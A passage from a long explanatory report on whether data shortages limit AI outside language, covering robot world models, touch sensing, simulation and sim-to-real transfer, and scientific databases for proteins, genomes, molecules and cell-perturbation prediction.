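The best evidence that video teaches the order of events comes from a test on 100 hours of cooking video. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2 part of a clip and had it predict what the cook would do one second later. It scored 39.7% on a measure of whether the right action was among its five best guesses, against 27.6% for the previous best system. Its other guesses also made sense, such as turning on the water before a cook washed a sink. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

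DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks is the best evidence that a robot can use such expectations, and it also makes DreamZero a good model for testing touch. In *HiTac-WAM*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three tasks that depend on contact, with 30 attempts at each. They then added touch sensors to the gripper and trained an extra part of the model to predict the sensors' readings.

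| Task | DreamZero | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Move a chip to a plate intact | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| Erase a blackboard | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Insert a USB plug | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Average | 31.1% | 72.2% |

Most of the gain came from choosing better movements, though the full system could also notice a mistake and try again. The robot succeeded 35.6% of the time when it chose among four candidate movements by how the imagined video looked, and 61.1% of the time when it also used the forecasts of touch. Movements that looked equally good on video evidently led to different contact at the fingertips.

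This took only 160 training recordings of touch data per task, but the team had to train the touch forecasts separately for each task. Web video has no touch data to pretrain them on. *HapticWorld* (2026) notes that none of the video world models it reviews predict force or torque.

An experiment in *ACTS* (2026) shows why exact positions would not be enough. A robot pushed a soft touch sensor 21.7 millimetres towards a block and reached its surface only after 20.1 millimetres. Two models predicted the sensor's reading, one from its movement alone and the other from its movement and the change in force. Only the second predicted the block's imprint, because the surface's location can't be worked out from the movement alone. So even if software solved Goldberg's grand challenge and recovered the cook's hand positions to the millimetre, a robot could still misjudge when its fingers meet the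 jug.

*DUO Policy* (2026) splits the work between two controllers. One learns from human video and moves the arm through open space. The other learns from 40 robot demonstrations and takes over when the robot is about to touch something. In a coffee-making test, the second controller took over to grasp the mug, insert the coffee pod and press the button. Without the human video, the success rate fell by 67.3 percentage points, because 40 demonstrations could not cover the whole workspace. A single controller trained on both kinds of data did 14.7 points worse than the pair, because errors from copying a human hand disrupted the steps that needed precision.

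## Can simulation turn a shortage of data into a need for computing power?

A physics simulator calculates the forces at a robot's fingertips, which video doesn't record. The program takes the positions of the robot and the objects around it, along with the robot's next command, and calculates what happens a few milliseconds later. A simulation of a robot pouring from a jug therefore comes with exact positions, contact forces and action labels. A computer can run thousands of copies at once, and nobody has to reset the scene by hand. If the calculations are accurate enough, a robot can gain more experience using only more computing power.

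Simulators already produce data quickly. Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated recordings for its GR00T N1 robot model in 11 hours, according to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI*. People would need about 6,500 hours to demonstrate as much, so the simulation was roughly 590 times as fast as one operator. At that rate, the 876 million hours in Goldberg's gap would take 169 years, or one year with 170 times the hardware. That would be expensive but possible. The simulated data would be as useful as real data only if the simulation matched the real world closely enough.

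### Go, where the rules are the simulator

A simulation of the board game Go matches the real game exactly, because the rules determine which moves are legal, how each one changes the board and who has won. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned from these rules without any human games. Given a position, its network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The program played against itself, using these estimates to search ahead before each move. Training then shifted the estimates towards the moves the search had favoured and the actual result, and the improved network played more games.

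DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had started from databases of games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that had also learned that way, and the same design mastered chess and shogi. So an AI could master Go without recorded games, the equivalent of web text. But AlphaZero had complete rules and an exact, automatic way to score every game, much as a proof checker scores a mathematical argument. Nobody has such complete rules for physical settings like a kitchen.

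### When the simulator is wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the differences between a simulated and a real environment from the effect of those differences on a robot's performance. They define the effect as

$$G(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

where π is the policy, the trained program that chooses the robot's actions, and J is its average score in each environment. When the real score is lower, the difference is the sim-to-real gap. Engineers can't remove every difference between the environments. Robot arms bend slightly under load, for example, and a battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard. But a policy can score equally well in two different environments if the differences don't affect its task.

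Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors worse, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well. If simulated surfaces can sink into each other, a robot may learn to push a lid through the rim of a jar.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi_{\theta};\xi)\right]$$

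Here θ is the policy's parameters, ξ is one set of physical properties, such as mass, friction and motor delay, and p is the distribution from which the computer draws ξ. Training maximises the average score over all the versions.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a gripper lifts a jug of mass m by pressing on it from both sides with force F. If μ is the friction coefficient, the jug stays up when

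$$2\mu F \ge mg \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

A 1.5-kilogram jug weighs 14.7 newtons. If two fingers grip it and μ is 0.5, each must press with at least 14.7 newtons, so a policy might learn to use 16. If the real jug is wet and μ is 0.4, each finger must press with 18.4 newtons, and the jug slips. If training instead varies μ between 0.3 and 0.7, the policy must learn to press with at least 24.5 newtons, which is enough to hold the jug anywhere in that range.

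The extra force can crush a jug made of thin plastic. If the plastic buckles at 20 newtons, no fixed grip works across the whole range, so the robot has to notice the jug slipping and adjust. This is why some engineers train policies to infer the current conditions from the last few moments of experience. *Physical AI* notes that randomising too widely also produces overcautious robots.

OpenAI took randomisation further when it trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Its software widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the hand performed well within the current range. In ten trials with a real cube, the hand succeeded six times when the solution needed 15 turns and twice when it needed 26. The project required months of large-scale training and a cube with built-in sensors.

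Training in varied scenes can also work better than training in one accurate copy. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which robots trained in several approximate versions of a real scene succeeded in 90% of attempts in the real one, compared with 25% for robots trained in a single faithful replica.

### Why walking came before handling

Legged robots now routinely walk on real ground after learning entirely in simulation. Most of the physics concerns the robot's own body, which is nearly rigid and which engineers can measure. In one early success, they recorded how the real motors responded to commands and added a model of that response to the simulator. Walking also tolerates small errors, since a foot that lands a centimetre out of place usually still supports the robot, and the next step can correct it. Once Nvidia's Isaac Gym ran both the physics and the training on one graphics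 chip, researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes.

Flying involves even less contact. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that trained in simulation and then beat human champions at racing.

Handling objects depends on what happens where surfaces meet. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a contact can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators approximate this with a few contact points and simplified friction, because the full calculation would be too slow. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, also lets objects overlap slightly to keep its equations easy to solve. If a peg is a tenth of a millimetre too wide for its hole and the simulator tolerates an overlap of two tenths, the simulated peg will slide in even though the real one would jam.

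### Object handling without real demonstrations

The best-known result from simulation alone is the Allen Institute for AI's *MolmoB0T* (2026). *MolmoB0T* generated 1.7 million recordings of simulated robots picking up and moving objects and opening doors and drawers. A planning program with access to exact positions controlled the robots, so no human had to demonstrate the tasks. The team varied lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and drew scenes from more than 200,000 simulated interiors.

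The resulting model, MolmoBot, picked up and placed real objects in 79.2% of 120 attempts. A version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data succeeded 39.2% of the time. But the models also differed in design. When the team trained a copy of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, on the simulated data alone, it succeeded 46.5% of the time. That was far better than π0 itself, so the simulated data was clearly valuable. But much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 probably came from its design.

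Adding recordings improved MolmoBot's grasping, but adding more simulated environments made little difference. With real recordings from handheld grippers, new places had mattered most. MolmoBot's vision system had already learned from ordinary images, which are real data but not from robots, and the team suspects this let it cope with unfamiliar rooms.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, took on assembly, where contact matters more. They used reinforcement learning, which rarely works on long tasks because a robot moving at random almost never finishes one. They solved this by starting practice attempts at every stage of the task. Some began with the gripper far from a table leg, some with the leg already in the gripper, and some with the leg partly in its hole. The robot learned the last step first and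 then worked backwards, without human demonstrations.

With this method, more computing power led quite directly to more skill. When too few copies of the simulation ran in parallel, the robot learned only the end of the task. The team then used the trained policies to produce 80,000 recordings, which taught a second policy to work from camera images. This second policy kept improving with more recordings up to that number, the most the team's resources allowed.

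Other groups have tried different robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) used AI models to choose the range of simulated conditions for robot hands, and averaged 78.2% success on six real tasks. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) tested a flexible arm that bends along its whole length. The table compares success rates in simulation and on real robots for policies trained without real demonstrations.

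| Task | Project | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing with a robot hand | *DexSim2Real* | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Grasping with a soft arm | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | 73% | 76% |
| Operating a switch with a soft arm | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | 73% | 78% |
| Inserting a peg | Yin and colleagues | 55.5% | 85.4% |
| Screwing in a table leg | Yin and colleagues | 43.7% | 56.4% |
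| Inserting a drawer | Yin and colleagues | 84.0% | 15.4% |
| Pulling open a door | *MolmoB0T* | 77.7% | 2 of 9 attempts |

Simulation predicted real performance well for picking and placing. For assembly, it sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated real performance, and an engineer relying on the simulated scores would have wrongly expected the drawer to be the easiest of Yin's three tasks. The door results come from only nine attempts, some of which had hardware faults. Yin's robots also succeeded partly by retrying, and inserted the peg on the first try only 22% of the time.

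*DexSim2Real* gives the clearest measure of how much careful randomisation helps. With basic randomisation, the success rate for picking and placing fell from 93.2% in simulation to 71.5% in reality, a drop of 21.7 percentage points. With the improved method, the drop was only 4.5 points.

Less specialised attempts have done worse. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35% with about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. Simulation is particularly weak on forces because touch sensors are hard to simulate. However, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a five-fingered hand that learned to adjust its grip in simulation, using a fast approximation of touch, and then handled unfamiliar real objects.

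Someone also has to build the simulated scenes, and AI agents have begun to help. *Physical AI* describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that turned videos of robot workspaces into simulations and wrote control programs in them. The programs succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on real robots. On a separate test of rebuilding scenes from video, the best agent reached 25.5% task success, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help.

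### What a little real data adds

*DEXTERA* (2026) trained three kinds of policy for robot hands, first on simulated data alone and then on simulated data mixed with a limited number of real demonstrations. The average real-world success rate rose from 35.0% to 62.5% for one policy, from 15.8% to 55.8% for another, and from 36.7% to 67.5% for π0.5. In a study of pushing objects across a table, simulated data multiplied success by between two and seven when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too. Making the simulator's physics more accurate helped more than making its images more realistic.

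Real data seems most valuable for the parts of a task where a robot touches an object. *SARI* (2026) used simulation to train a robot to approach an object, and real demonstrations for the steps that involved touching it. When objects were in positions not included in the real demonstrations, the robot's success rate ranged from 81% with a book to 25% with a drawer.

In *Zero-HLM* (2026), humanoid robots trained only on simulated data succeeded more often on average than robots trained on real data, across three long tasks that combined walking and handling objects. Adding real data to the simulated data did not reliably improve the results, apparently because the real and simulated images looked too different.

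Even projects that use no real demonstrations often rely on real measurements. Yin's team measured the friction and delay in the robot's joints and matched the simulated cameras to the real ones. These measurements took far less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations, but without them the computing power would have gone into simulating a robot that differed from the real one.

### Simulators that learn from video

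Engineers can train a network to produce the pictures, the physics or both, instead of writing equations. The simplest version keeps real recordings and changes only how they look.

Xiaomi's robotics team did this with a 38-billion-parameter model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026). For each recording, software estimated the distance to every point in the scene. The model then generated new images with the same shapes but different tables, backgrounds and lighting. The robot's movements stayed the same, so the original action labels still applied. The team collected about 40 hours of real demonstrations for each of three tasks and added about 40 hours of generated ones.

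They trained one copy of π0.5 on the real recordings and another on the mixture, then tested both with unfamiliar tablecloths and lighting, including disco lights. The copy trained on the mixture scored 63.2% on average, compared with 36.9% for the other. These scores measure progress, with partial credit for each step, although the paper's abstract calls them success rates. Each figure comes from only 27 attempts. Under familiar conditions, the extra data made no real difference and slightly lowered the score on some tasks.

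Repainting uses computation to replace the work of recording in many different rooms. A single graphics chip takes about 5.4 seconds per image, even after the team made the process 83 times faster. At that speed, repainting an hour of video from one camera at ten frames per second would take about 54 hours.

Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer does something similar with the output of a physics simulator, turning plain simulated scenes into realistic video. But the generator might move something that the label depends on. If it shifts the jug's handle by two centimetres, the labelled grasp is no longer correct.

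Nvidia's DreamGen generates the movement too. Its developers trained a video generator on recordings of one robot, then had it produce clips of that robot doing familiar and new tasks. A separate model inferred the robot's actions between frames. Starting with teleoperated recordings of a single pick-and-place task in one location, they used the generated clips to teach a humanoid robot 22 new behaviours, some in unfamiliar surroundings.

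### Can a generated clip teach anything new?

Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast that simulated experience lets a system rehearse and compare alternatives, but that information about the world still has to come from outside. In a hand-built simulator, it comes from people who write down the equations of motion, so a physics simulator is a little like text in that it also contains the results of human thought. In a learned simulator, the information comes from the recordings used in training.

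This is correct, but it limits robots less than it seems to. AlphaZero had no information beyond the rules of Go, yet it found better moves than its predecessor, which had learned from human games, by working out what follows from those rules. DreamGen's robot had never practised most of its 22 behaviours, but the system's video generator had learned from footage of other things moving. The generator applied that knowledge to the robot's body, so the new information came from existing video and didn't require new robot recordings.

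A method called VLAW provides a more direct test. It uses a robot's real attempts to improve a video model, then trains the robot further on attempts that the video model generates. This raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original robot model. It also did 11.6% better than training directly on the successful real attempts, so the generated attempts got more out of the same real data.

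Levine's objection matters more when the recordings leave something out. People mostly record successful demonstrations, so a video model trained on them tends to predict that every grasp will work. A robot that practises in such a model can't learn what a slipping jug looks like. Some researchers now let robots play freely with objects to record slips and collisions, but this again requires real robots.

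Levine also expects simulation to become more useful as models learn more from real data. He compares this with language models, which benefited from synthetic data only after pretraining on a lot of human text.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Simulation can replace real data when its errors are small compared with the errors that the task tolerates. The plastic jug shows how this works. It slips if the grip is too weak and buckles at 20 newtons, so a fixed grip can work only if

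$$\mu > \frac{mg}{2\times 20\ \text{N}} = \frac{14.7}{40}\approx 0.37$$

An engineer who knows only that μ is between 0.3 and 0.7 can't rely on the simulator to find a safe grip. But a few pulls with a force gauge might show that μ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and then a grip of 19 newtons will always work. Those few measurements could help the engineer more than thousands of extra simulated lifts.

Measurement can't correct a simulator that leaves out something important. A robot trained on simulated drawers without soft-close dampers may stall at a real drawer that has one, whatever friction values the engineers choose. MolmoBot is limited to rigid and hinged objects because cloth and other soft materials are still hard to simulate accurately.

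The condition is therefore easy to meet when placing a cup on a table, which tolerates errors of a centimetre or more, and hard when inserting a tight-fitting plug. Chemists and materials scientists have an advantage because physicists already know the equations that govern electrons in molecules, although solving them accurately takes a lot of computing power.

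## Do scientific databases do for science what the web did for language?

Besides computed molecules, scientists share protein structures, genomes and measurements of living cells in public archives. One of these, the Protein Data Bank, made possible AlphaFold, AI's best-known success in science. If such archives could do for laboratory science what the web did for language, data would be scarce mainly in robotics.

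### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape takes an experiment, such as shining X-rays through a crystal of the protein. Laboratories have sent the shapes they find to the Protein Data Bank since 1971. *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026), a notice from RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner, counts 246,905 experimental structures on 1 January 2026. If the average structure contained 500 amino acids, the archive would hold about 120 million amino acids. GPT-3 learned from roughly 2,400 times as many tokens.

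Each structure was expensive to determine. RCSB PDB's *Impact* assumes that repeating an experiment would cost $100,000 on average, and estimates that replacing the archive would cost more than $20 billion. A later RCSB PDB estimate is more than $23 billion. Laboratories spent this money, much of it from public grants, to answer their own questions, so AI developers got the results free, as they did with web text. The archive itself is cheap to run, and checking and filing a new structure cost about $420 in 2023.

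The structures also come in a consistent form. The archive introduced a shared file format in 1976. Contributing was voluntary at first, but *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* recounts how community pressure led journals and grant agencies to require it for publication. Contributors must now also submit the underlying measurements, and software checks each structure against them. According to *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026), this consistency mattered more to the success of structure prediction than the number of structures.

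That success was AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, but it also used two other kinds of data.

One was the record of evolution. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* describes AlphaFold 2's use of alignments, in which software lines up the same protein from many species, one sequence per row. Suppose the 40th amino acid carries a positive charge and the 90th a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 40th negative, the protein may stop working unless the 90th becomes positive. Over thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A network can infer from this pattern that they touch, even though they are 50 places apart in the chain. AlphaFold 2 could therefore extract information about shape from sequences, which are far more plentiful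 than known structures.

The other was AlphaFold's own output. DeepMind trained a first version of the network on experimental structures, used it to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, and kept only the confident predictions. It then trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and the experimental structures. The second network had to reproduce the shapes from deliberately degraded inputs, and it became more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

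AlphaFold 2 beat its rivals by a wide margin in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its predictions were often as accurate as lower-resolution experiments. A public database now contains more than 200 million of them, about 800 for every experimental structure.

Other developers now train on those predictions. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about them. It learned from the Protein Data Bank and the AlphaFold database, and software generated some of its training examples. For a question such as how far apart two amino acids are, the software calculated the correct answer from the structure the model had just predicted, so nobody had to write it.

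The shortage of data no longer matters much for predicting the shape of a single stable protein, but drug designers need to know how a protein binds a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict both shapes together, and they also learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on how closely the protein and molecule resemble examples in the training data. That is a serious weakness for designers seeking new kinds of drugs.

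Movement is harder still, because many proteins switch between shapes and some have no fixed shape. Few experiments record this, so models that predict a range of shapes learn partly from rough simulations. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) tested such a model by adding and removing parts. Extra components had no detectable effect, and weakening the model did little harm. Only changing the source of the training data improved agreement with experiments. The tests used one fairly small scale of model, but they suggest that data is the limit here.

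More experiments will add data only slowly. Scientists deposited 5,306 structures in the first quarter of 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). At that pace, the archive would take nearly 12 years to double. Developers can also redesign their models. *SeedFold* (2025) found that widening a folding network's layers improved it more than adding layers did, but it also noted that the number of experimental structures remains limited.

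### DNA and protein sequences

Genetic sequences are the closest thing in biology to the web. GenBank, a public archive started in 1982, holds 2.6 billion of them. Laboratories deposited them while doing other research, and the format is simple because DNA can be written as a string of four letters.

A model can learn from DNA the way a language model learns from text, by predicting what comes next. Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.7 million genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Those genomes contain about 300 billion letters, roughly the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters from organisms of every kind. But each letter is one of only four and holds at most two bits of information,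 so 9 trillion letters amount to about 2 terabytes, around 45 times less than LeCun's estimate for the text used to train a large language model.

Levine argued that text is valuable because people have already done the thinking. Natural selection has done something similar for genomes. Organisms with a badly damaged essential gene usually die without descendants, so the sequences that scientists find are mostly ones that work. A model can use this to judge a mutation:

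$$s=\ln\frac{p(\text{altered sequence})}{p(\text{original sequence})}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to a sequence. If the altered version is a thousand times less probable, s is about −6.9, which suggests that such changes have rarely survived evolution. The method doesn't need mutations labelled as harmful. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Evo's predictions of function, made without further training, rival those of specialised models.

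The survey also credits Evo with establishing scaling laws for DNA like those for language. Larger models trained on more letters predict the next letter better. It is less clear that they also do better on the questions biologists care about. *C3P* (2026) reports that, in a test on promoters, the stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is, Evo did worse than PromoGen2, a model about 47 times smaller (149 million parameters) trained only on 59 million promoters. In the experiments on protein movement, a larger protein language model helped only with proteins that have a stable fold.

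These results show that lower prediction error doesn't always make a model more useful, as with robots. One likely reason is that a model is scored on every letter it predicts, including letters that reflect only which species are closely related, while biologists want to know what the letters do. The results don't show that accuracy has stopped rising with size everywhere.

Genomes also don't record which genes each type of cell uses. Nearly every cell in a person has the same DNA, yet a nerve cell and a liver cell use different genes, so models need measurements as well as sequences. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind model trained on measurements of gene activity and related signals from human and mouse tissues. The model takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and a description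 of a cell type, then predicts activity in that cell. With its threshold set so that 90% of the variants it flagged did change a gene's activity, it found twice as many of them as earlier models. The sequences were already available, but this gain depended on atlases that laboratories had built cell by cell.

### Molecules and materials

Chemists can produce data without an experiment by using density functional theory (DFT), which estimates the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from how their electrons are spread out in space. Tracking every electron separately would take far too long for all but tiny molecules. A neural network trained on many DFT results can predict energies and forces much faster than DFT calculates them, which makes long simulations practical.

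The largest such collection for molecules came from Meta and its collaborators. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) reports more than 100 million calculations, which took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 66 hours on a single processor core for each calculation. Meta supplied nearly all of that computing from servers that would otherwise have sat idle. A million cores could have finished the work in nine months. A company with enough computers can therefore build in a year a dataset that would take laboratories decades.

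Uniformity is also easier to achieve with computed data. *UMA* (2025), which describes a family of models for atoms, explains that chemists had already made dozens of datasets, but these were hard to combine because their DFT settings varied in type and quality. For Open Molecules 2025, Meta used one high-quality setting for more than 80 elements. Structural biologists needed years of committees and journal policies to agree on standards, whereas Meta's team could choose its own setting.

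Coverage still depends on what researchers choose to calculate. Networks used to simulate crystals of organic molecules had been trained mostly on isolated molecules, so *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) supplied data on crystals. Software packed 50,000 molecules into more than 230,000 possible crystals, and DFT calculations showed how the atoms in each would settle.

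A network can also help choose the next calculation. DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, started from public databases of computed crystals, such as the Materials Project. Its network proposed new crystals that ought to be stable, DFT calculations tested the most promising ones, and the results joined the training data for the next round. GNoME found about 380,000 new crystals that are stable according to DFT. The loop works like Goldberg's data flywheel, but it needs only computers, not customers or other machines.

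The drawback is that a network trained on DFT learns to imitate DFT. Its error on a real molecule has two parts:

$$E_{\text{model}}-E_{\text{real}}=(E_{\text{model}}-E_{\text{DFT}})+(E_{\text{DFT}}-E_{\text{real}})$$

Each E is an energy. More training data shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged, because every example contains the same approximation. This can matter a great deal. The speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, so the error ΔE multiplies the predicted speed by

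$$e^{\Delta E/RT}$$

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. An error of 4 kilojoules per mole therefore changes the predicted speed by a factor of five, even if the network copies DFT perfectly.

A robot simulator with inaccurate friction has the same weakness, but chemists can correct it more easily. They can repeat a few thousand calculations with a more accurate and much slower method, then train the network on the difference between the two sets of results. DFT can't show how to make a material, though. A crystal that it predicts to be stable may still be impossible to make, and the database doesn't include records of attempts to make it.

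### Cells

Predicting what a cell will do is harder, and the results here are the most disputed. In a typical experiment, scientists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene's activity up or down, then measure the activity of every other gene in each cell. A program that could predict the outcome would let them screen thousands of possible drug targets on a computer.

Biology has a lot of data. Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory in California, offers an atlas of more than half a billion cells. Several groups have trained large networks on smaller collections of millions of cells, hoping to repeat the success of language models. But scientists had not experimentally altered most of the cells before measuring them.

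Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven networks, five of which had first been trained on large cell atlases. They used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half, and the team repeated this with five random splits.

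One of the rival methods was simple arithmetic. To predict the effect of changing genes A and B together, it added up their separate effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here y_A and y_B are the gene activities after changing A or B alone, and y_0 is the activity in untouched cells. If changing A raises a gene's activity from 5 to 7 and changing B raises it to 6, the formula predicts 8 for changing both. The formula uses no data on paired changes, yet all seven networks made substantially larger errors.

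The interesting cases are those where the sum is wrong because the two genes interact. The team found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possibilities. No network was better at spotting them than a rule that always predicts no change.

The team also tested the networks on changes to genes that had not been changed in their training data. No network consistently beat a forecast that used the average response to all the other changes. The only method that did was a simple linear model first trained on gene-change experiments in a different type of cell. Training first on atlases of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit.

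So experiments in which somebody had changed a gene were more useful than millions of undisturbed cells. Like film without action labels, an atlas of undisturbed cells shows how things look but not what happens when somebody intervenes. The test was limited to four datasets, all from cancer cells, but the team asked the networks' developers to check the code. *Systema* compared three methods with simple averages on ten datasets and also found little difference. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that the networks look better on some newer measures and considers the question open.

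Arc Institute turned the problem into an annual contest. In 2025, teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells, using models trained on other genes in the same cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet beat naive methods on every measure. Almost all had larger errors across all genes than a method that predicted the average. The winners combined neural networks with ordinary statistics.

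The 2026 task was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of disturbing types of cell that they had seen only undisturbed. The organisers argued that biologists need such predictions because many diseased or rare cells can't survive these experiments in a dish.

The results came in November. According to a Chinese trade report, DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the leading teams all began with measured responses to changes in the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them for the new cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 298 already appeared in public experiments on two other types of cell. The winning team, from the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.4399 against 0.3348 for the runner-up. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, its own collection of gene-change experiments. The runner-up, a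 team of two independent researchers, cleaned up and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The company in third place trained a large network on more than 37 million cells, but it too corrected the network's output with earlier experiments.

The models were good at predicting the part of the response that all cells share, but they overstated how alike the responses of different cells were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the top ten models' predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real responses. The models also predicted far too many effects. A change typically altered 22 to 44 genes noticeably, but the winning model usually predicted about 500. One of Arc's advisers said the models added little to a direct measurement in another type of cell.

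A clear improvement followed within days. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, described a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners that had learned from 564 million cells, written out as 500 billion tokens. The team then trained it on 15,905 different interventions, including drugs, in 235 cell lines. It predicted only how each response differed from the average one:

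$$\delta_{\text{residual}}=\delta-\mu$$

Here δ is the measured change in each gene's activity and μ is the average change. This forces the model to learn what is particular to a cell or a drug, which the contest entries got wrong.

Repeated experiments never agree exactly, so the team scored each method against the best result the noise allowed. Across 32 tests, CellGemma captured 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covered as many kinds of test. The team also searched 15,000 compounds on a computer for any that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells attack. Some of the compounds it picked did so in the laboratory and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, though the effect varied between cell lines.

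This reverses the earlier finding that large models can't beat the average, but the model still misses half the signal. It also doesn't show that the number of cells was responsible, because the model combined a larger atlas with a new training target and many more interventions. Interventions are the scarcer kind of data. Changing each of the 20,000 human genes alone in all 235 cell lines would take 4.7 million experiments, and changing every pair would take 47 billion.

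### One question per database

The table sets out what each collection can teach a model and a closely related question that it leaves open.

| Data | Who paid | What a model can learn | What the data leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | research funders, over five decades | the shape of a protein | how the protein moves |
| Genomes | research funders, since the 1980s | which sequences evolution tolerates | which genes each cell uses |
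| Open Molecules 2025 | mainly Meta | the energy of an arrangement of atoms | how to make the molecule |
| Cell experiments | research funders and companies | how gene activity shifts after an intervention | whether a patient would recover |

Each of these questions has a fixed kind of input and answer, which is why scientists could agree on a format and why success on one doesn't easily carry over to another. The Protein Data Bank holds the shapes of many thousands of proteins, but a model trained on all of them still can't predict how fast one of them changes shape. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* argues that researchers who study folding have powerful tools but no comparable archive of protein movements, because laboratories measure those movements in different ways. Such an archive would need its own formats and rules for what contributors must report.

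The web had almost no shared standards, but one training procedure works for all its text because a recipe, a physics lecture and an argument about football are all strings of words. Scientific databases are more accurate and consistent, but each covers only what its founders chose to measure.

Their success does weaken one part of the case for language's uniqueness. The Protein Data Bank was tiny compared with the web, but it was enough because the question was narrow, the answers were reliable and evolution provided a second source of clues. A field with a similarly narrow question may need only 250,000 careful measurements, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

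### Can somebody commission the next one?

If data of this kind can be bought, the shortage is a matter of money. The largest attempt to buy it so far is the Virtual Biology Initiative, which Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, began in April 2026 with $500 million. In October, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a total of $1.8 billion to produce open data for predicting how cells respond to interventions.

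| Contributor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring technology, $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy | more than $500 million over five years | measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | more than $500 million | datasets from past spending |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | technology and datasets |

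The National Institutes of Health had already spent about $500 million of the total, which leaves around $1.3 billion in new commitments, part of which will go to instruments and computing. Even the whole sum is about 6% of the estimated cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank. This comparison understates what the money could buy, since measuring a cell is far cheaper than solving a protein structure, and a planned programme wastes less effort than thousands of laboratories working separately.

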